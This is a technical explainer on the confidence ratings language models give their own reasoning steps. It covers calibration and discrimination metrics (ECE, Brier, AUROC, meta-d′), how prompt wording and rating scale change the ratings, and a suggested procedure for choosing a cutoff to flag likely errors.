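# Confidence ratings that language models give their own reasoning steps, and how to set a threshold for flagging them

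## What a confidence rating for a reasoning step means

A confidence rating for a reasoning step is a number, usually between 0 and 100, that a language model writes to estimate how likely that step of its reasoning is to be correct. Developers ask for these ratings because one wrong step can make a long solution wrong, and checking only the final answer doesn't show where the error is. If steps with lower ratings are wrong more often, a system can flag every step rated below a cutoff, such as 40, and send only those steps to a person, to a second model, or back to the original model for another attempt.

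A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate work before answering. Reasoning models, which developers train to do this at length, can write hundreds of paragraphs on one problem.

### Where one step ends

Researchers have no agreed definition of a step. *TRACES* (2026), a study of when to stop a model's reasoning early, lists four ways to divide the text: by token or sentence, by paragraph, by having the model write separators as it reasons, and by asking a model to segment the output. Most researchers divide it into paragraphs at every blank line. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury* that this rule can split a code snippet or an algebraic derivation, and that it works less well for models that use few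 line breaks. They split the text only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. They chose not to use a language model to segment the text because its divisions change from run to run and it can alter the wording.

How the reasoning is split into steps changes the error rate per step. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), splitting 100 chains of thought into sentences instead of paragraphs raised the average number of steps per solution from 111.7 to 182.3. If each solution contains exactly one wrong step, the share of wrong steps falls from about 0.9% to about 0.5%, although the reasoning is the same. An error rate per step, and any threshold tuned to it, therefore applies only to the splitting method used to measure it.

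### A number written as text

Verbalized confidence is a confidence value that the model writes in its output. It differs from probability-based confidence, which software computes from the model's token probabilities, and from consistency-based confidence, which measures how far several sampled answers agree. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that a written rating is generated text like any other, so it may reflect training patterns, the phrasing of the prompt or the fluency of the reasoning just before it. A model that writes "95" need not have any internal quantity equal to 0.95. The literature also uses the term loosely. For example, *EpiCaR* (2026) uses "verbalized confidence estimation" for a probability-based measure, the probability a model assigns to "yes" when the prompt asks whether its answer is correct.

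The idea dates from 2022 and first applied to whole answers. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each answer with a confidence such as "61%", which they called a "verbalized probability". The training set held about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. They set the target confidence for each answer to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so right and wrong answers of the same type received the same label. They then tested the model on unfamiliar arithmetic and measured the mean squared error of its confidence, expressed as a percentage (lower is better). On questions with several correct answers, the written confidence had an error of 22.0, compared with 34.1 for giving every answer the same confidence and 37.4 for using GPT-3's answer probabilities. On multiplication and division, its error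 was 15.5, no better than the 15.3 for constant confidence and worse than the 10.4 for answer probabilities.

A few weeks later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models of up to 52 billion parameters propose an answer and then judge whether it was true or false. They used the probability the model assigned to "True" as its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, this value was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. It separated right from wrong answers much better when the prompt included twenty examples and other sampled answers for comparison. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. They tried having the model write this prediction as a percentage (0%, 10%, 20% and so on), but saw no major gains in early experiments and switched to a value from an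 extra output layer.

Scores for single steps came from a different line of work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They used these to train a second model, called a process reward model, to estimate the probability that each step was correct. Asking the solving model itself to rate each step as it writes combines the two ideas and takes much less work, since it needs neither labels nor training.

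### Step, cumulative and final-answer confidence

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open-weights models number their steps and write two percentages after each one. The first, step confidence, is the model's rating of how likely that step is to be correct on its own. The second, cumulative confidence, which the prompt called "On-track", is its rating of how likely it is that every step so far is correct. Final-answer confidence is a separate rating of how likely the finished answer is to be correct, and the model usually writes it once at the end.

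The chain rule of probability connects the first two. Let c₁ be the probability that step 1 is right, c₂ the probability that step 2 is right given that step 1 is, and so on. The probability that the first k steps are all right is then

c₁ × c₂ × … × c_k.

Multiplying the ratings of ten steps at 0.95 each gives 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, so a solution in which every step looks safe has about a 40% chance of containing an error. Lightman and colleagues scored whole solutions by multiplying the step probabilities.

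The calculation assumes that each rating is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right. If each rating is instead the probability that the step is right regardless of the earlier steps, multiplying the ratings may not give the cumulative probability. The cumulative probability is then at most the lowest rating and at least 1 minus the sum of the steps' probabilities of being wrong. For ten ratings of 95, that range is 50% to 95%. A prompt that asks only "how confident are you in this step?" does not specify which kind of probability the model should give.

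In a long solution, even high confidence in each step can leave a low chance that every step is right. *TRACES* reports that a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 14 steps per problem on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 95 on MATH500 (harder school and competition problems) and 469 on AIME (an American competition for strong high-school students). If each step has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all the steps in a 95-step solution are right is less than 1%. At 99% per step, it is 38%. To be 90% sure of all 95 steps, a model would need to be about 99.9% sure of each, which a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100 cannot express.

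The models in Theron's experiment did not multiply their step ratings to get a cumulative rating. At the first wrong step, their average cumulative rating was within half a point of their step rating. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 9.2 points above the product of the step ratings so far. The two kinds of rating may be consistent if the step ratings are unconditional, but the cumulative ratings add almost no information, so a developer who asks for both should not expect two independent signals.

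A model's confidence in its final answer can justifiably differ from its cumulative confidence, because a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer. Theron used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which could see the reference solution, to find the first error in each solution. Of 2,017 solutions with an error, 231 (about 11%) still reached the correct answer. In another 32 solutions, the answer was wrong but the judge found no wrong step. A model could therefore reasonably give 30 to a step and 80 to the final answer.

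Some papers instead rate each step by the chance that the model will eventually reach the right answer from that point. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note that researchers use the name "process reward model" both for models that estimate this chance and for models that estimate whether the step itself is correct. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports calibration at each step position, but it had no labels for individual steps and scored the confidence against the final answer. The paper states that its curves concern eventual success and are not direct evidence about the steps. What a rating estimates can also depend on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question at all, and confidence after reasoning as an estimate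 of whether this particular answer is right. The meaning of a result about "step-level confidence" therefore depends on what the researchers compared the number with.

After the first error, it becomes unclear what it means for a step to be correct. Suppose step 3 claims that 7 × 8 = 54 and step 4 adds 6 to get 60. Step 4 follows from step 3, but its result is false. A rating of 99 for step 4 is reasonable if it means that the step follows from step 3, but badly wrong if it means that the result is true. If it means confidence that step 4 is right given that the earlier steps are right, the rating cannot be tested, because step 3 is wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues mark only the first wrong step for this reason. Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling there, partly to limit the cost of human labelling.

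### Low ratings and high ratings as flags

A system can flag a step when the model solving the problem rates its confidence in that step below a cutoff, or when a second model rates the chance of a fault above the cutoff. If the cutoff is 40, a rating of 30 leads to a flag in the first design but not in the second.

In some published systems a higher score means a step is more likely to be correct, and in others it means the step is more likely to be wrong. *LegalReasoner* (2025), which checks reasoning about court judgments, flags a step when a verifier's quality score falls below a threshold. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) computes a risk score and flags a step when the score exceeds the threshold. Using a second model to rate the steps doesn't determine the direction either. In response to the prompt in *ConfProBench* (2025), a second model states the probability that each step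 is *correct*. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses both conventions. It codes a faulty step as 1 but uses the probability of 0 as the step's score, so a higher score means the step is more likely to be correct.

A developer who reuses a cutoff of 40 when switching between fault ratings and correctness ratings changes its strictness as well as its direction. If the two ratings were exact complements, a fault rating above 40 would correspond to a correctness rating below 60, so flagging correctness ratings below 40 instead would move the cutoff by 20 points. Some of these scores are also not probabilities. The score in *LegalReasoner* is the lowest of three values, for the step's correctness, progress and potential, and the risk score in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* combines an assessment of the step with its position in the solution. A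 developer can't reliably infer from a score of 0.4 on such a scale how often steps with that score are wrong.

### Measuring the ratings

In the following example, a model has rated 1,000 of its own reasoning steps, 50 of which are wrong. The numbers are invented, but the ratings cluster at the top of the scale, as real ratings do.

| Rating | Steps | Wrong | Share correct | Gap between rating and share correct |
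|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 95 | 300 | 12 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 90 | 120 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 80 | 60 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 20 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of being correct. Ratings are perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the steps with that rating is correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the steps into groups, or bins, of similar ratings and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

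ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of steps in group b, N is the total number of steps, acc_b is the share of steps in the group that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With one group per rating, the table gives 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0 + 0 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.013.

That is a very good score, even though the ratings are far off in the only group that matters for a cutoff of 40. A rating of 30 means a 70% chance of error, but only 45% of the steps in that group are wrong. Because the group holds just 2% of the steps, this 25-point gap adds only 0.005 to the total.

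The ECE also depends on the bins, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) cautions. With ten bins of equal width, the ratings 95 and 100 fall into the same bin. One is slightly too low and the other slightly too high, so the two gaps partly cancel and the ECE of the same table drops from 0.013 to 0.007. Lin et al. and Kadavath et al. used bins with equal numbers of items, so their calibration errors are not directly comparable with those from equal-width bins.

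The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − z_i)²

where c_i is the confidence in step i, and z_i is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong step with a rating of 100 costs a full point, and a wrong step with a rating of 30 costs 0.09. From the top row of the table to the bottom, the squared differences add up to 5.00, 11.55, 10.80, 9.60 and 6.20. The total is 43.15, and the score 0.043. Lower is better, but even perfectly calibrated ratings do not reach zero unless every one of them is 0 or 100.

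If every rating were replaced with 95, the overall percentage of correct steps, the ECE would be exactly zero, because all the steps would fall into a single group whose confidence equals its accuracy. But any cutoff would flag either all 1,000 steps or none. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use this case to show that good calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to rank correct items above incorrect ones. The Brier score is only slightly worse for the constant rating, at 0.0475 compared with 0.043 for the ratings in the table.

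The reason is visible when the Brier score is split into three parts, a step known as the Murphy decomposition:

Brier = uncertainty + reliability error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the overall error rate and is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Reliability error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within groups, and is 0.00133 in the table. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy of 0.95, and is 0.00568. The constant rating has no reliability error and no resolution. When wrong steps are rare, uncertainty makes up most of the score, so useful and useless ratings get similar scores.

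Real measurements show the same pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found an ECE of 0.036 for verbalized confidence, 0.037 for a signal from the model's internals and 0.043 for agreement between samples. These differences were within the margin of error, but agreement between samples had more than twice the resolution of verbalized confidence, an advantage that someone comparing the signals by ECE alone would miss. The pooled figures come from somewhat different sets of questions for each signal.

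The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) explains it in terms of pairs: draw one correct and one incorrect item at random, and AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher rating. Ties count as half:

AUROC = (pairs with the correct step higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

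The 950 correct and 50 wrong steps form 47,500 pairs. The numerator is 38,430, so the AUROC is 0.81. A constant rating gives 0.5, the same as chance. For comparison, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions to predict whether it would know the answer. Its AUROC was 0.86 on trivia and 0.62 on grade-school mathematics.

AUROC does not measure calibration. If every rating in the table were multiplied by 0.4, the AUROC would still be 0.81 because the order of the steps would not change, but a cutoff of 40 would flag 500 steps instead of 20. AUROC also averages over all possible cutoffs, whereas a working system uses one.

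Precision and recall describe what happens at that one cutoff:

precision = wrong steps flagged / all steps flagged

recall = wrong steps flagged / all wrong steps

Flagging steps rated below 40 in the table catches 9 wrong steps among 20 flags, a precision of 0.45, and misses 41 of the 50 errors, a recall of 0.18. A higher cutoff would find more errors but raise more false alarms, so the choice depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. If a programmer reverses the comparison by mistake, the system flags the 980 steps rated above 40, of which 41 are wrong. That precision of 0.042 is slightly worse than picking steps at random.

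Published figures for step flags can be similar. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, experts examined 15 flags that a judge model raised in solutions with correct answers and confirmed 7 as errors, a precision of 0.47. Together with an automatic arithmetic check, the judge found 36% of the flawed steps in those solutions, at a precision of 0.70.

Precision means little without knowing what share of items are wrong. A system that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals that share, which is 0.05 in the table. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on records of AI agents at work, and one judge did nearly this, flagging 99% of the faulty records and all of the clean ones. If 5% of records are faulty, that judge's precision is 0.05.

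The same dependence makes benchmark figures hard to apply to ordinary use. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang and colleagues) reports a precision of 81.7% and a recall of 62.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of competition mathematics, on a benchmark where about 42% of the steps are wrong. These figures imply that the judge flagged about 10% of the correct steps. If it flagged the same shares of wrong and correct steps in a set like the one in the table, where 5% of the steps are wrong, only about a quarter of its flags would be on wrong steps.

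## Asking the model for a rating

A developer who wants step ratings has to choose the wording of the request, the scale, when the model gives the rating, and whether it does so while solving the problem or in a separate call. All four affect the ratings, so a cutoff of 40 doesn't mean the same thing in two systems that ask differently. Most experiments on these choices concern ratings of whole answers, and their results may not apply to ratings of steps.

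### Wording

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, wrote a prompt for step ratings that later researchers reused. It tells the model to break the problem into K steps, give its confidence in each, and then give an answer with an overall confidence. After the reasoning for each step, the model fills in "[ONLY the confidence value that this step is correct]%". The prompt doesn't specify whether the model should assume that the earlier steps are right. It also includes a general note that confidence indicates how likely the *answer* is to be true, so a model could rate the answer instead of the step.

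Xiong and colleagues multiplied the step ratings to get a confidence in the final answer. On GPT-3.5, they compared this with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one rating at the end. Averaged over five datasets, multiplying the step ratings raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.60 and left the ECE at 0.24. On grade-school mathematics, the ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.22. These scores compare the product with whether the final answer was correct, so they don't show whether the ratings of individual steps were any good.

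Two later groups tried versions of the same prompt. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) summarize theirs as "Break down the problem into multiple steps, each with your confidence", which doesn't specify whether the model should rate the step or the solution so far. They tested it on four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and found it no better than simply asking for an answer and a confidence. They attribute this to reasoning models already working in steps without being told to.

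*Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence partway through a solution as the chance that the final answer will be correct. It uses the multi-step prompt as a baseline on three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The prompt's AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.67 on five datasets. On a sixth, the 2024 AIME competition, it was between 0.12 and 0.30, far below chance, but the competition has only 30 problems and models of this size solve few of them. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the prompt asks about the step, not the final answer. Theron's prompt avoids some of this confusion by asking for step and cumulative confidence separately.

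Smaller changes in wording can also affect the ratings. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared seven versions of a confidence request, some with a different scale and others with a different key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence"). The ratings scored 0.913 on the paper's robustness measure, where higher means steadier, compared with 0.986 when only the prompt for the answer changed. *Look It Up* (2025) tried two nearly identical requests on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet with 100 queries, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. The paper treats this as reassuring, which is reasonable for ranking answers but less so for applying a fixed cutoff. A correlation of 0.86 leaves about a quarter of the variance in one set of ratings unexplained by the other, and it would stay the same if one wording lowered every rating by ten points.

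Rewording the request hasn't fixed overconfidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looks for the internal components that inflate stated confidence in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Under three alternative wordings, six to eight of the ten most important components were the same as under the original. Telling the model to be cautious also made little difference. When Xiong and colleagues opened the prompt with "You are a cautious GPT" instead of "You are a confident GPT", AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.59 and ECE rose from 0.27 to 0.28.

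### The scale

Most prompts ask for a rating from 0 to 100 without justifying that range. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested the choice of range on six main models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two LLaMA-4 models and two Qwen3 models. The questions came from three datasets covering general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions. The prompt asked for an answer and then for a whole number between two limits, with the lower limit labelled as no confidence and the upper one as absolute certainty. Only the limits changed between conditions. In pilot runs without the instruction to write a whole number, about 8% of replies contained decimals or ranges such as "85–90".

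On the standard scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and each model's three most common ratings made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, in 42.1% of cases, and was right in 85% of those. Xiong and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023, when most ratings were multiples of five between 80 and 100.

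To compare scales, Dai and Wang used meta-d′, a measure that psychologists use to study how well people judge their own accuracy. It splits the ratings at one cutoff into high and low confidence. If H is the share of correct answers with high confidence, and F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, then

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If a model gives high confidence to 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, meta-d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. If its ratings carry no information about correctness, H equals F and meta-d′ is zero.

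The comparison of scale lengths included a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. The table gives the average over all seven models, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column lists the ratings that count as high confidence at a cutoff of 0.9 of the range, one of the two that Dai and Wang used.

| Scale | Average meta-d′ | Ratings above 0.9 of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 (1.28–1.40) | 5 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 (1.39–1.51) | 10 |
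| 0–20 | 1.59 (1.53–1.65) | 19, 20 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 (1.43–1.55) | 46 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 91 to 100 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model. Dai and Wang argue that a very short scale leaves too few distinctions, while a long one gives the model more chances to fall back on a familiar round number. This fits the results on general-knowledge questions, where GPT-5.2 wrote multiples of five in 94.2% of replies on the 0–100 scale and 61.3% on the 0–20 scale. The 0–20 scale's advantage stayed the same when the researchers made the model's sampling more random, told it to act as a forecaster, or reversed the labels at the two ends.

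The gain is small, however. If a model gives high confidence to 90% of its correct answers, raising meta-d′ from 1.51 to 1.59 would lower the share of wrong answers with high confidence from about 41% to 38%. The intervals for the two averages overlap. Only three models (GPT-5.2, LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-30B) have a published interval for the difference itself, and all three of those intervals exclude zero.

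Dai and Wang also report a lower ECE on the 0–20 scale, but most of the improvement seems to come from the binning. For GPT-5.2 on general knowledge, the ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. They also report the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which in studies of people compares self-judgement with task performance. Their d′ comes from the same confidence ratings split at a different cutoff, so the ratio doesn't have that meaning here.

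The main limitation for flagging is that both cutoffs, 0.9 and 0.95 of the range, are at the top of the scale. The experiment shows that a 0–20 scale separates "almost certain" from the rest slightly better than a 0–100 scale. It provides little evidence on whether ratings below 8 out of 20 pick out errors better than the equivalent ratings below 40 out of 100.

Dai and Wang also tried to steer the models away from the numbers they used most by changing the limits of the scale, which mostly made the ratings worse. Raising the lower limit to 20 had no significant effect. On a scale of 60 to 100, ratings still clustered near the top, and meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.38 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.22 to 0.85 for Qwen3-30B. On a scale of 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of replies were clearly outside the permitted range, and multiples of five still made up 58% to 68% of ratings, although they are only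 7 of the 36 permitted numbers.

### Few ratings fall below 40

Dai and Wang report that the middle 90% of ratings on the 0–100 scale spanned 7 to 12 points, depending on the model. Since each model's most common rating was 90 or higher, about 95% of ratings must have been roughly 80 or above. A cutoff of 40 would have flagged very few of these answers, even though the models got 19% to 32% of them wrong.

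In their study of verbalized confidence priors, Wang and colleagues found much the same in three smaller open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B). They sampled ten answers per question on a large collection of mathematics problems. For each model, fewer than 5% of the ratings were below 0.5, and the ratings of wrong answers were also concentrated at the top of the scale. This limits how many errors a low cutoff can catch. Qwen3-8B got about 39% of its answers wrong on a held-out part of the collection. Assuming a similar error rate on the rest, flagging every answer rated below 0.5 would catch less than 13% of the errors (5/39), even if all of those answers were wrong, and a cutoff of 40 out of 100 could catch no more.

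That limit does not apply to steps, because both studies collected ratings of answers. Incorrect steps are usually much rarer than incorrect answers. If only 2% of steps are incorrect, a perfect rater would put only 2% of its ratings below 40, so a model that gives few low ratings may be rating well if those ratings fall on the incorrect steps. A cutoff of 40 will probably still produce few flags, because the model would have to rate a step it has just written as more likely wrong than right.

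The concentration of ratings also limits the choice of cutoff. If almost no ratings lie between 40 and 80, moving the cutoff within that range changes almost nothing. Near the top of the scale, a one-point move can have a large effect. If GPT-5.2 rated steps as it rated answers, raising the cutoff from 95 to 96 would flag another 42% of all steps, assuming ratings below the cutoff are flagged. Training can spread the ratings out, but a developer using an off-the-shelf model effectively has only a handful of cutoffs to choose from.

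### Words instead of numbers

A prompt can also ask for a phrase, which software then converts to a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers the model ten phrases, each tied to a band of probability, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) through "Unlikely" (0.3 to 0.4) and "Likely" (0.6 to 0.7) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). A cutoff of 0.4 flags the four lowest phrases, ending with "Unlikely". The prompt in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also asks for verbal categories, which the researchers convert to equally spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Researchers choose the numbers in both designs, but showing the model the bands, as the first prompt does, makes it more likely that the model uses "Likely" for the same probabilities the software assigns to it.

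In their study of confidence priors, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence in four formats. On eight mathematics benchmarks, AUROC was 0.74 with the words low, medium and high, 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities in steps of 0.05 or 0.01. On eight benchmarks of general reasoning, the order was the same for AUROC, but the words had the lowest ECE, at 0.24 compared with 0.33 for probabilities. This is probably partly because "high" counted as 0.75, so the trained model could never state a higher confidence, which limits overconfidence on benchmarks where it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. For flagging, where ranking matters more than calibration, these results favour numbers over a three-word scale. They don't show how an untrained model would do with ten phrases.

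### A distribution over answers

Another way to counter overconfidence is to make the model consider alternatives. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models to list all possible answers and give each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For open-ended questions, they included "None of the above" so that the model could assign probability to answers it had not listed. They compared this method with asking for one answer and one rating, and with a "top-k" request for the two best guesses, whose probabilities did not have to add up to any particular total.

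Asking for a distribution gave the best calibration for all four models in the main comparison. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.263 with a single rating, 0.178 with two guesses and 0.136 with a distribution, and its AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.734 and then 0.760. Accuracy barely changed. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more in calibration, with ECE falling from 0.425 to 0.202, but its AUROC rose only from 0.658 to 0.670.

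Removing either detail of the request made calibration worse. Without the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose to 0.223. Without "None of the above", Qwen3-4B's ECE on open-ended questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501. Rescaling the numbers with software afterwards sometimes improved calibration further but lowered AUROC, especially on open-ended questions.

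Wang, Ma and Liu tested final answers, and the method transfers to only some steps. When a step computes a value or chooses between named cases, the model can list other values or cases and spread its probability over them. Steps that choose a method or rewrite an expression have no natural list of alternatives. For these, a distribution over "correct" and "incorrect" gives the same information as a single rating, without the benefit of comparing answers.

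### When to ask, and in which call

The multi-step prompt asks for each rating immediately after the step, while the model is still solving the problem. This takes little extra computation and lets a system stop the model before it builds on a bad step. In agent tasks, the system may also be able to flag a step before the agent takes an action that can't be undone. But asking for ratings can change the solution. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 80.3% when it reasoned freely to 76.2% with the multi-step prompt, and its accuracy on questions about dates fell from 73.2% to 63.6%. On the other three datasets, accuracy changed by about two points or less. The prompt also forced the model to divide its work into steps, so the ratings may not have caused the drops. Mei and colleagues saw no comparable effect in reasoning models.

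A model that rates a step immediately also can't use information from later steps. Han and colleagues studied this with models they had trained to estimate the chance of a correct final answer. They adjusted the confidence after the first paragraph by mixing in confidence estimates from possible continuations. On commonsense questions, this reduced the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 0.153 to 0.126. In a separate comparison, they took ratings at the ends of paragraphs, every 30 tokens, or at points where the model's next-token probabilities showed uncertainty. Paragraph ends gave the lowest average ECE on two of three datasets and tied for the lowest on the third. It therefore seems sensible to wait until a thought is complete, though an untrained model rating a step may behave differently from these models, which were trained to estimate eventual success.

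The alternative is to ask in a separate call, after the solution is finished. Xiong and colleagues did this for answers and called it self-probing. A new chat session receives the question and the proposed answer, and the model briefly explains how likely that answer is to be correct. The prompt specifies that the rating should refer to the proposed answer, not to whichever answer the model now prefers. Of the methods they tried, self-probing most consistently outperformed a plain request on GPT-4, while asking for several guesses did best on GPT-3.5.

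Mei and colleagues gave the second session the full reasoning as well as the answer. They compared a neutral request, a request to find flaws, and a request to find flaws with the model's original rating removed. The neutral request slightly increased the average calibration error on three difficult datasets, and both requests to find flaws reduced it. The effect depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and its share of ratings between 90 and 95 nearly doubled. All three models date from early 2025, so these results don't show which current models would benefit, which is a reason to test the model in use.

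### A recommended procedure

No experiment described here compares complete procedures for rating steps. The following one combines the choices with the best support.

1. Let the model solve the problem without asking for ratings, then have software number the steps. This avoids the loss of accuracy that Xiong and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5. If the system has to intervene during the solution, ask at the end of a paragraph and compare accuracy with and without the request.

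2. Ask for the ratings in a new session that contains the problem and the numbered steps but no earlier ratings, and tell the model to look for errors first. The support comes from self-probing on GPT-4 and from two of the three models that Mei and colleagues tested. Because the third got worse, run the same steps through both designs before choosing. One call can cover all the steps. A call for each step would multiply the cost, by 95 for a solution with 95 steps.

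3. State exactly what the number means, including whether it assumes that the earlier steps are correct. The support for this is logical and not experimental.

4. Use whole numbers from 0 to 20, with both ends labelled. Dai and Wang's results favour this scale, by a small margin and for answers only. A team that already has labelled ratings on a 0–100 scale has little reason to discard them. Multiplying by five converts the new ratings to the old range, but the two sets are still not interchangeable, because the models distribute their ratings differently on the two scales.

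A prompt that follows these rules could read:

> Below are a problem and a solution with numbered steps. Check each step for errors and describe any you find. Then rate how likely each step is to be correct, assuming that all earlier steps are correct, as a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 20 (certainly correct). End with one line per step, containing only the step number and the rating.

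5. Where a step produces a value, consider asking for a distribution over possible values, including "none of these". This had the largest measured benefit of any change to the request, but it makes replies longer, and the evidence again concerns answers.

6. Fix the wording, the scale and the model version, and collect a few hundred ratings before setting a cutoff. Plot how often each number occurs. If nearly all the ratings are 18, 19 or 20, a cutoff of 8 will flag almost nothing, and the plot will show this before anyone has labelled a single step. Any later change to the prompt requires a new plot, since even the two nearly identical requests in *Look It Up* did not produce the same ratings.

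## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities and agreement between samples

Software can estimate a model's confidence from its written rating, the probabilities it assigned to its tokens, the agreement between several of its solutions to the same problem, or its internal activations. The last three require more access to the model or more computation than prompting it for a rating, so they are worth using only if they separate correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning better than the rating does.

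### How the other signals work

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a model writes "408" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the answer probability is 0.72. The product shrinks as text gets longer, even if every token is safe: 300 tokens at 0.99 each give 0.05. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p_t)

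Here p_t is the probability of token t and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99, the product is 0.40 and the perplexity is 1.26. The inverse of the perplexity, 0.80, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Entropy takes into account all the tokens the model could have written at a given position:

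H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is summed over the whole vocabulary, so unlike the probability of the chosen token, it also reflects how many alternatives the model had. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats when a single alternative has the other half and 2.65 nats when 50 alternatives share it equally.

Software can compute all three from the run that produced the solution, with almost no extra computation. It needs either the model's weights or an API that returns probabilities. If the API returns probabilities for only the top few tokens, the software can't compute exact entropy. In 2025, Mei and colleagues noted that the best closed reasoning models generally didn't give access to this data.

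P(True), the self-check that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022, takes one extra call. *EpiCaR* gives the usual formula:

P(True) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, P(True) is 0.75. How well this works without training depends on the model. On competition mathematics, *EpiCaR* reports an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen3-8B and 0.54 for Llama-3-8B, which is barely above chance.

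A similar method can make written ratings more fine-grained. In their study of confidence priors, Wang and colleagues began the model's rating with "0." and read the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next. Each digit stands for a band of ratings, such as 0.9 to 1.0 for the digit 9. They averaged the midpoints of these bands, weighted by the digits' probabilities. If the digit 9 has a probability of 0.7, 8 has 0.2 and 5 has 0.1, the result is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.89. Even if a model writes 0.9 for nearly every step, those steps can get different scores this way, which could help separate ratings that cluster at the top of the scale.

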